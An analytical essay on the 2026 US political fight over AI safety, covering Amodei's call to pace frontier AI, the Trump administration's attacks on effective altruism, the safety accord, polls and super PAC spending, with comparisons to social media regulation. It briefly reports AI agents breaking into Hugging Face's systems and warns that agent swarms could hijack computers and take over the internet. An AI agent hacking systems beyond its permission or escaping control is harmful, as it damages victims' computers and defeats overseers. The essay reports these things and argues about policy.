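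That Saturday, 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026; Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*). It argues that AI development should slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

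Amodei thinks the idea of a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling later ones. He believes that researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
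2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. The claim that advocates treat safety as an absolute does not fit his essay well. His father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He knows that delay harms people, but he asks for some anyway because he thinks it would be short and useful.

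Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

### Trump and Sacks reply

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September. In posts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, reproduced by Mother Jones, he said that the people predicting destruction by AI had previously predicted destruction by climate change, and that the earlier "HOAX never worked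 out for them".

A hoax requires somebody who knows that the story is false. Coxon gave up shares and Hubinger embarrassed his own employer, so neither seems likely to be a hoaxer, though both could be wrong. The comparison with climate change doesn't help Trump's argument much either. The world has warmed roughly as climate scientists forecast, and few of them forecast extinction. If warnings about AI turn out the same way, the moderate ones will be about right and the most extreme ones wrong. The people warning about AI also aren't simply the same people who warned about climate change, since they include Steve Bannon, who never campaigned against climate change.

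Trump wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the AI companies and had stopped Amodei from doing bad things, so he was not arguing against all control of AI. Critics who fear concentrated control should like this arrangement less than a licensing agency. A company can hardly plan around one man's opinion of it, whereas it can read an agency's rules in advance and challenge its decisions.

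David Sacks made a better argument the same day. He wrote that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, they were free to slow down and should stop pretending they needed permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He also said they wanted an approval process to replace product liability, because they would owe enormous damages if one of their models enabled a serious cyberattack.

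Sacks had reason to worry about a cartel. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and the public would need to supervise any exception. But he didn't address the main reason for an agreement, which is that a company slowing down alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. His point about liability doesn't apply well to Amodei's later proposals, which would preserve liability.

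Some Republicans did not follow Trump. John Thune, the party's leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against the worst risks, including biological weapons. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed putting government auditors inside the laboratories and creating a federal "kill switch" for dangerous agents. Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because of China but said the models had to be safe. By 25 September, Gold thought Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

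### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Pentagon gave the campaign its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", in a graphic on X that promised American dominance in AI. On 15 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the call to slow down came from a deep-rooted and rather dystopian ideology. The philosopher Peter Singer believes this was the first public attempt to link Amodei's appeal to effective altruism. But the Los Angeles Times quoted the slogan in its report on Trump's posts of the day before.

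The New York Post joined in, describing effective altruists as "woke elitists" and globalists. It then ran a story about the partner of Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because she writes about sex and goes to sex parties. Mother Jones notes that the story barely discussed Soares's work.

In the week of 21 September, Axios reported that a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) says the memo attacked effective altruism as alarmist, globalist and cult-like. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) says it also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to their concern for animals. The same article reports that Sacks calls the organisations behind the push for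 tougher rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The charge had shifted somewhat from safetyism. Someone accused of safetyism can answer by showing that they do consider trade-offs. "Effective altruism" is the name of a movement, so its opponents could respond to a warning by describing the movement's members. Michael and Sacks accused advocates of exaggerating and of serving their own interests, but they said much less about any refusal to make trade-offs.

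Some of the descriptions were accurate. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, and says that some have argued for open borders. But the movement also has critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accuses it of giving Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. The right can object to the movement's left-leaning members and the left to its billionaire donors, but neither objection helps anyone judge whether an AI system could escape control.

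### What effective altruists replied

Singer's 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, and the memo called him an important intellectual forerunner. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer says the memo exaggerated his importance and brought up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced anybody. He took the Pentagon's slogan for satire when he first saw it.

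Singer defends effective altruism by pointing to its results. GiveWell, which recommends charities, estimates that the $2.6 billion its donors have given will save more than 340,000 lives. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61 per cent would have spent the movement's resources on present suffering, human or animal, and 35 per cent on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He thinks concern about AI has grown a great deal since then, inside and outside the movement.

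Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a similar case to the news agency AFP in the article Khaleej Times carried. He said AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but global health has received much more money for years. He admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the giving pledge Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, although this means nobody tells its story.

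These replies are evidence against the memo's picture of a doomsday cult, but they don't help resolve the dispute about AI, because a movement can save hundreds of thousands of children from malaria and still be wrong about superintelligence. Singer is more persuasive when he says that he has never been a doomer and has often complained that the movement pays too much attention to extinction. He still wants controls on AI because he thinks it could do extremely serious harm without killing everyone, so his case doesn't depend on longtermism.

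Singer also fears that Trump has turned AI safety into a partisan weapon, as he did with climate change, and so made international cooperation impossible. That was too gloomy, since during Xi's visit that month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded.

### Was the backlash organised?

On 25 September the newsletter Model Republic published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and some attacked METR, the group that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator. Others argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary.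 All nine lines of attack had long been in use, and each became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast or political groups the industry supports. But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. A few were on the left and dismissed fears about safety as industry hype.

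The analysis is useful for mapping the campaign, but it can't show that anybody directed it. Johnston picked the accounts because they were pushing the message, so they were bound to look busy when the message was popular. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so people who had always thought the fears were silly would have started posting on 8 September without any instructions. AI tools can misread sarcasm or mistake a quotation for an endorsement. Johnston also takes a side in the dispute, referring to the attackers' "less-than-pure motivations".

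To show coordination, he would need evidence of payments, shared drafts or instructions. The White House memo comes closest, but Axios reported it only in the week after the first attacks. He would also need to apply the same method to the other side. If dozens of accounts chosen for praising Amodei's essay had ties to Anthropic or to effective altruist donors, a chart of their posts would look just as suspicious.

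Michael told Fox News that there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign to scare people", and that it served the leading companies. The Dossier describes a "blitz campaign" backed by money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and treats Amodei's agreement with Coxon as suspicious. It also quotes Vice President Vance, who suspected that the big companies' request for regulation was a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competitors.

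Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise the risks of AI and that they deserve scepticism. Their funding doesn't explain Coxon, and it is no better evidence of coordination than Andreessen's money is. The Dossier makes a better point when it calls the proposed evaluators like-minded members of San Francisco's "AI safety gang", because evaluators who share one set of beliefs may overlook the same things. Companies could address this problem by also admitting some evaluators who doubt that the danger is large.

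### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a safety agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use for dangers in areas including hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensure that the models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outsider should check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports.

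The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings.

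Trump did not strictly contradict himself, since a model can break into a hospital's computers without taking over the world. But the instruction about unintended hacking dealt with the behaviour that had alarmed Amodei in July, and he later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his own. The administration mocked the people who gave the warning but asked companies to take some of the precautions those people wanted. The meetings should also have worried anyone who shared Sacks's fear of a cartel, because some of the industry's largest companies would use them to write its standards together.

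On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. Agencies would therefore describe ordinary chatbots with nearly the same word that advocates use for the machines they fear most. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will now have to define it carefully.

### What the polls measured

Most Americans did not think the danger was a hoax. Forlini reports a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll on 3 November said AI would do society more harm than good.

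Forlini writes that feeling against AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The two polls can't confirm this because they asked different questions of different groups, and someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may never have thought about extinction. Many people were also already uneasy in March, when 66 per cent of American adults in an Ipsos poll cited by Singer wanted AI development to slow down. The clearest sign of change comes from Blue Rose Research, which found, according to Johnston, that AI gained more importance in the public's mind in one week of September than in the whole previous year. That finding measures attention, though, and Trump's posts may have added to it as much as Coxon's did.

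"At least a moderate risk" is also hard to interpret, because one person might mean 2 per cent by it and another 40 per cent. The answer shows that most people take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that they share Hubinger's or Geoffrey Hinton's estimates.

National averages can hide the effect of a partisan slogan. Suppose that 60 per cent of Republicans and 60 per cent of Democrats were worried, and that the Pentagon's slogan lowered the first figure to 50 but annoyed enough Democrats to raise the second to 70. If the parties were the same size, the average would still be 60, and a pollster who looked only at the average would conclude that the slogan had no effect. A proper test would show the slogan to a random half of a sample and a neutral text to the other half, then compare the answers within each party. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned texts about existential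 risk in this way, but they didn't test an attack on a movement.

### The super PACs

Both camps spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, and its donors included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Amodei. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (NDTV Profit and Stan, 2026) gives the main figures.

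| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spending on the Bores primary | about $15 million for him | more than $8.1 million against him |

The spending figures add up to at least $117 million, yet Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Stan cites, puts the total for AI super PACs at $79 million. The tracker counts only money spent on 68 House and Senate seats. The larger figure comes partly from Public First itself and includes other spending, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Other state races, general advertising and running costs probably account for the rest of the gap.

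Leading the Future also announced $140 million in commitments, far more than it spent. Donors don't always pay what they commit. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected.

They objected because of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future made him its main target, and he lost. His defeat was probably the group's most prominent success, but it was weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future spent to stop him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat also mobilised advocates. In October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and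 Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the general election, Leading the Future won a larger share of its races than Public First, 85 per cent against 59, mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Stan says that most Republicans whom either camp supported lost, but this is based on Fortune's tally of only the closest races. The worst loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future had spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state.

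Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. It also supported a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear dangers. Some of Leading the Future's winners may disappoint its donors. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, whom it had helped become governor of Florida, endorsed state regulation of AI.

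### Why the election was not a verdict on the charge

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". They were bad for Leading the Future, but they are weak evidence of whether voters accepted or rejected the attack on AI safety.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections whatever the issues, so a Democrat who supported AI regulation and won in November might have won without mentioning it. The two AI groups' spending was also small compared with other spending on the election. Musk alone put in more than $445 million, about four times their combined total.

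Opposition to data centres makes the results even harder to interpret. Chow thinks that anger about them helped to produce the Democratic victories. Stan says that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, so the two probably cover different sets of votes. People oppose a data centre because of its demand for electricity and water or because they don't want it next door. They can do so while considering superintelligence a fantasy, and people who fear superintelligence may not care where data centres are built. Trump treated the two complaints as one in his posts, and advocates make the same mistake if they count every vote against a data centre as a vote for AI safety.

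A race between two similar candidates who disagreed only about the danger of AI would have been a better test. The groups spent most on the Bores primary, where the two leading candidates were on the same side of that question. In South Carolina the candidates differed on nearly everything, and the nickname that stuck to Graham was about data centres.

Politicians may still treat the result as a warning. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that a bill on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate. Its opponents therefore need only 41 senators, or a president willing to veto it, to block it.

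Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators when Amodei proposed legislation later in November, but no law required it to keep them.

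## Comparison with the fight over social media

People on both sides of the AI dispute treat social media as a warning. Critics of AI safety point to platforms that hid true reports in the name of safety, while its advocates point to governments that let companies sign up a generation of children before anyone had checked the effects. Someone could accept both points and think that officials interfered too much with adults' speech online and did too little to protect children.

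### How "trust and safety" came to mean censorship

Technology companies have used the phrase "trust and safety" since at least 1999 for the people and policies that protect their users, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). The work grew quickly after the 2016 American election, during which Russian operatives posed as Americans on Facebook. Facebook said its safety and security staff grew from 10,000 to 40,000 in five years, according to Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021).

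Most of these people were not judging anyone's opinions. When Facebook was expanding the teams to 20,000 people in 2018, only 7,500 reviewed content, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). Much of what reviewers remove is spam, fraud or child abuse. Other staff looked for covert influence campaigns, and Facebook had broken up more than 150 of those by the time it published *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021).

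But the platforms also made political decisions, and some were bad. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes two. In 2020 Facebook demoted what it considered conspiracy theories about the origin of the coronavirus, although American intelligence agencies later took the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously. A month before that year's election, several platforms suppressed a report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they wrongly believed that Russian hackers were behind it. These false alarms kept people from reading about matters of great public interest, and they are the critics' best evidence that a well-meaning safety team can do real damage.

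Elon Musk agreed with them and bought Twitter in 2022. He immediately halved its workforce, dismissed nearly a third of the trust and safety team and readmitted more than 6,000 banned users.

### What Murthy v. Missouri left open

Platforms may remove whatever posts they like, but the First Amendment limits the government's power to make them do so. In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials for pressing platforms to take down posts about the pandemic and the 2020 election. Their evidence included a message from a White House official who, unhappy with Facebook's answers about vaccine misinformation, told the company that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople also mentioned changing antitrust law and the statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. A district judge ordered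 officials to stop pressing the platforms, and an appeals court largely agreed.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Because they wanted an order about the future, they had to show a substantial risk that an official would soon cause a platform to restrict one of them. That was hard to show because Facebook had expanded its rules on COVID misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began writing to it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a flagged post broke no rule. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to proving a connection, but Facebook had started restricting her before almost all of its relevant contacts with the government.

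The justices therefore never decided whether officials had violated anyone's right to free speech. In a footnote, Barrett declined to say what test courts should use to tell persuasion from coercion. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, where it continued until a new administration took office, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes it as dismissed.

The Trump administration settled Murthy v. Missouri in March 2026, and allies of the plaintiffs celebrated the settlement as proof of a censorship regime. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that it does not prove this, because by then both parties wanted the same story on the record. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, since critics accused her former research group at Stanford of helping the censors. But the U.S. District Court for the Western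 District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* supports her argument, because in it the parties agree that the settlement is not an admission of anything. The injunction lasts ten years and covers three agencies, five platforms and the plaintiffs' own posts. It does not cover the White House, whose messages had been the most aggressive. Two of the original plaintiffs had left the case because they had taken jobs in the federal government.

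The decree allows officials to tell a platform that a post is false, but not to threaten to punish the company for leaving it up. This distinction is useful and would also work for AI. A government institute that tells a developer about a dangerous flaw it has found in a model is providing information, while an official who threatens a company over its chatbot's political answers is doing what the plaintiffs in Murthy complained of.

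### Meta's retreat

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would stop paying outside organisations to check facts. In a video quoted in Hammer's *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), he said the system had reached "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta would rely instead on notes that users write and rate, as Musk's platform does. It also dropped some rules against criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* treats the announcement as a concession to Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. Even if it was, Zuckerberg may have been right about the mistakes.

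The replacement, community notes, also has problems. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) reports that notes became about 17 per cent more helpful after users worked on them together, but cites earlier research showing that they often appear only after a post has spread widely. A late correction does little for someone who already believes the post, though it also can't hide a true story the way the platforms hid the laptop story.

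### From posts to chatbots

Marc Andreessen has sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008. In his June 2023 essay on the a16z website, he wrote that he had closely watched the fights over "trust and safety" and that the same people now wanted to decide what AI could say. He accepted that every platform needs some restrictions, for example on child pornography. But once a company has a system for removing even the worst content, he wrote, governments and activists will demand that it remove ever more. He called this slippery slope "not a fallacy" but "an inevitability". Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of AI censorship.

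A good example came within a year, in February 2024, when Google's image generator drew popes, Vikings and America's founders as people of the wrong race or sex because Google had tuned it to produce diverse pictures. That December, UnHerd (2024) quoted Andreessen as saying that political control of AI was a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, and perhaps a million times. His reason was that AI will run schools, hospitals and government offices. He has a point, because a user can usually see that a platform has deleted a post but can't see which answers a chatbot has learned to avoid.

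Andreessen's claim that content restrictions inevitably expand has not held up. Musk and Zuckerberg both loosened restrictions on their platforms within weeks of deciding to. Andreessen also wrote that "AI alignment" was the term of people who worry about offensive speech, but it has long been the term of people who worry about losing control of AI. In the same essay, he treats harmful speech as a separate risk from killer machines and criminal misuse, so his censorship argument applies to only one of the fears about AI.

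The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that "safety" is now used to disguise political censorship in AI, as "misinformation" was during the pandemic. Its main example is a question that Musk popularised, whether a chatbot would call the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner a man if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A model that refuses has been badly trained, and the people who trained it deserve the mockery. But nobody can infer from its answer whether the same model would help make a nerve agent, or whether an AI agent built on it would hack into a hospital.

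### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump raised the same question in July 2025, when he signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), uses milder language. Agencies may buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model. A company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem must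 pay to have its product removed.

The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and a government is entitled to want accurate software. But companies usually train one model for all their customers, so a condition on federal contracts can change the answers everyone gets. "Neutral" is also hard to define, because the order lists ideas such as unconscious bias as part of an ideology, while some psychologists would defend them as findings. People who objected when officials pressured Facebook have reason to watch closely how officials enforce this order.

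The order does not address weapons or loss of control. On the same day, the White House published an AI action plan that told federal experts to test advanced models for dangers in hacking and biology. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between wanting chatbots to speak more freely and wanting the government to know whether they could help a terrorist.

Stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions is different from censoring political opinions. Suppose a company tests its chatbot before release by asking whether voter ID laws are fair and how to make a known virus spread more easily. A rule about the first answer will favour somebody's politics. The second answer is dangerous only if the instructions work, which biologists can check whatever their politics, and a refusal doesn't keep anyone's opinion out of the debate. Rules to prevent loss of control are even further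 from censorship. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the problem was what they did to its computers, and requiring companies to isolate agents under test would not silence anyone.

The worry about censorship also applies to AI safety, though in milder forms. A crude filter against biological weapons might block a student's question about how vaccines work, so companies should measure how often they block harmless questions. Disclosure laws can raise problems too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and police hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A company's account of how it tests whether its AI will help make nerve agents is much less like a political opinion, and a careful legislator would limit disclosure laws to subjects of that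 kind.

### Haidt and the charge of panic

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media "rewired" childhood after about 2010 and caused much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. He wants phone-free schools, no smartphones before about 14, no social media before 16, and far more unsupervised play.

Critics quickly accused Haidt of spreading a panic. The journalist Taylor Lorenz said that people had once used the same arguments against comic books and radio. The psychologist Peter Gray, a former colleague who also champions free play, complained that adults answer every problem young people have by taking away another freedom. Gray's complaint is very close to the charge of safetyism, a word Haidt himself had made famous.

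Haidt answers that parents have protected children too much offline and too little online. He sees no contradiction, because a child learns something from falling off a climbing frame but little from scrolling until two in the morning on apps whose engineers are paid to keep her scrolling. He also says that parents today are reacting to what they see in their own children, and that many young people want limits themselves.

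Haidt's position is coherent, but it depends on phones doing serious harm. If they do only a little, keeping every fifteen-year-old off social media starts to look like the overprotection he used to condemn. In 2023 he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that AI would make social media more harmful and proposed several new rules, so critics of AI safety who borrow his term "safetyism" can't assume that he would agree with them.

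### How large the effect is

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* in Nature and wrote that science does not support its central claim. She argued that most studies find no effect, a small effect or mixed results, and that teenagers may turn to social media because they are already troubled. She also feared that blaming phones would distract people from the real causes. Haidt replied that he relied on experiments as well as correlations, that the decline in teenagers' mental health began at about the same time in several countries, and that his critics had no better explanation. The last argument is weak, because the lack of a better explanation doesn't show that his is correct.

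In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Haidt objects that the average hides a stronger link among girls who use social media heavily, for whom he and his colleagues find correlations nearer 0.2. In a study published in January 2026, researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression later.

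Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Staying off Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.04. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) Another team compared colleges that got Facebook early, between 2004 and 2006, with colleges that got it later. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

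Effects this small can still matter if they reach everyone. If mental health follows a bell curve and 10 per cent of teenagers are ill enough to need treatment, then social media making everyone worse by 0.06 standard deviations would raise the share to about 11.1 per cent. In a country with 25 million teenagers, that is more than 250,000 extra patients. But doubling the share from 10 to 20 per cent would take a change of 0.44 standard deviations, about seven times as large, and the share of American adolescents reporting a major depressive episode roughly doubled between 2010 and 2019. Changes in screening and hospital records may explain part of the rise in the official figures, but suicides among young Americans also rose.

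Haidt can answer that these experiments miss the main harm. A girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends, but if they all quit, they might start meeting again. The college study partly deals with this, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, and the effect was still small. But that was a Facebook for adults, without smartphones or a feed designed to hold their attention. As for his remedies, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English schools in 2025 and found that pupils were no happier where phone rules were strict. Social media probably does some harm to some children, but it probably isn't the main cause of a doubling in depression.

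### Australia's ban and the American juries

Australia acted while researchers still disagreed. Since 10 December 2025, platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Neither children nor their parents can be fined. In January 2026, the country's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15, so many must have been duplicates or abandoned. By the end of March, the regulator had reported that many children still had accounts, and it was investigating several of the largest platforms.

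Counting accounts can show whether companies are obeying the law, but not whether children sleep better or feel less anxious. The rules changed nationwide on one day, so there is no unaffected group of Australian children to compare with. One fair test would compare otherwise similar people just under and just over 16, although friendships between the two groups would make the law's effect harder to measure.

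In the United States, juries acted before Congress did. In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products compulsively since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because federal law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post. Both companies said they would appeal.

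These verdicts don't settle the argument between Haidt and Odgers, because a jury decides only whether a company wronged a particular person or broke a particular law. They are better evidence about permissionless innovation. The courts did eventually deal with the harm, but only after Instagram was more than fifteen years old. That delay is tolerable when the victims are alive to collect damages and the company can afford to pay.

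### Did governments wait too long?

At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Sam Altman asked for licences, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and must not repeat the mistake with AI. Advocates of AI regulation often say this. David Collingridge explained why acting in time is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments could easily change a technology while it is young but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British commission on cars, which worried most about the dust they threw up from unpaved roads.

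In 2006 the U.S. House voted 410 to 15 to make many schools and libraries block social networks, for fear of sexual predators. The bill died in the Senate. Predators were a real danger, as the jury in New Mexico heard twenty years later, but hardly anyone in 2006 was thinking about depression or endless scrolling. The bill would have kept children off MySpace in the library, but it would not have covered the phones they soon had in their bedrooms.

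The claim that governments should have restricted social media much earlier is doubtful. They would have had to guess the harm, and researchers still disagree about how large it is. The case that governments waited too long to investigate is much stronger. By 2019 Facebook's own researchers had told colleagues that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, but the public learned of this only when an employee leaked internal documents in 2021. The surveys behind this finding were far from conclusive, but independent scientists could have started better ones years earlier if a law had given them access to the companies' data.

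Since nobody can foresee much, Collingridge advised people to look actively for their mistakes and to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily reverse. In AI, this advice favours published tests, reports of incidents and laws that expire. It also counts against irreversible decisions, such as releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download or creating an agency that nobody can later abolish.

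Social media was easier to change than the dilemma suggests. Musk and Zuckerberg each changed the rules for hundreds of millions of people very quickly, and Australia closed millions of accounts in a few weeks. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already copied. That gives advocates of early action on AI a better argument than anything that happened with Facebook.

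| | Speech on social media | Children on social media | Severe risks from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Falsehoods spread, or platforms suppress true reports | Anxiety, lost sleep, sexual exploitation | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, at worst extinction |
| Evidence | Clear cases of wrongful suppression; no Supreme Court ruling on whether officials coerced platforms | Small average effects; strong disagreement about girls and heavy users | A real attack by AI agents; weak and indirect evidence about extinction |
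| Reversibility | Platforms can restore posts and accounts, but nobody can rerun an election | Companies can change their designs; a child can't repeat her adolescence | Developers can withdraw hosted models but not downloaded ones; extinction is permanent |
| Effect of rules on speech | Direct, since the rules decide what people may post | Large, since bans exclude teenagers and age checks can expose adults' identities | Large for rules on a chatbot's opinions, slight for tests of dangerous abilities |
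| Industry's stance | Expanded moderation under pressure, then cut it back | Mostly resists bans and contests the verdicts | Split between laboratories that warn of the danger and investors who want light rules |

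## Comparison with nuclear power, genetic engineering and the ozone layer

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so we can't learn much from it about how often warnings about a technology prove right. People have had longer to learn the effects of nuclear power, genetic engineering and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Their histories include false alarms and missed warnings, sometimes both for the same technology.

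### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

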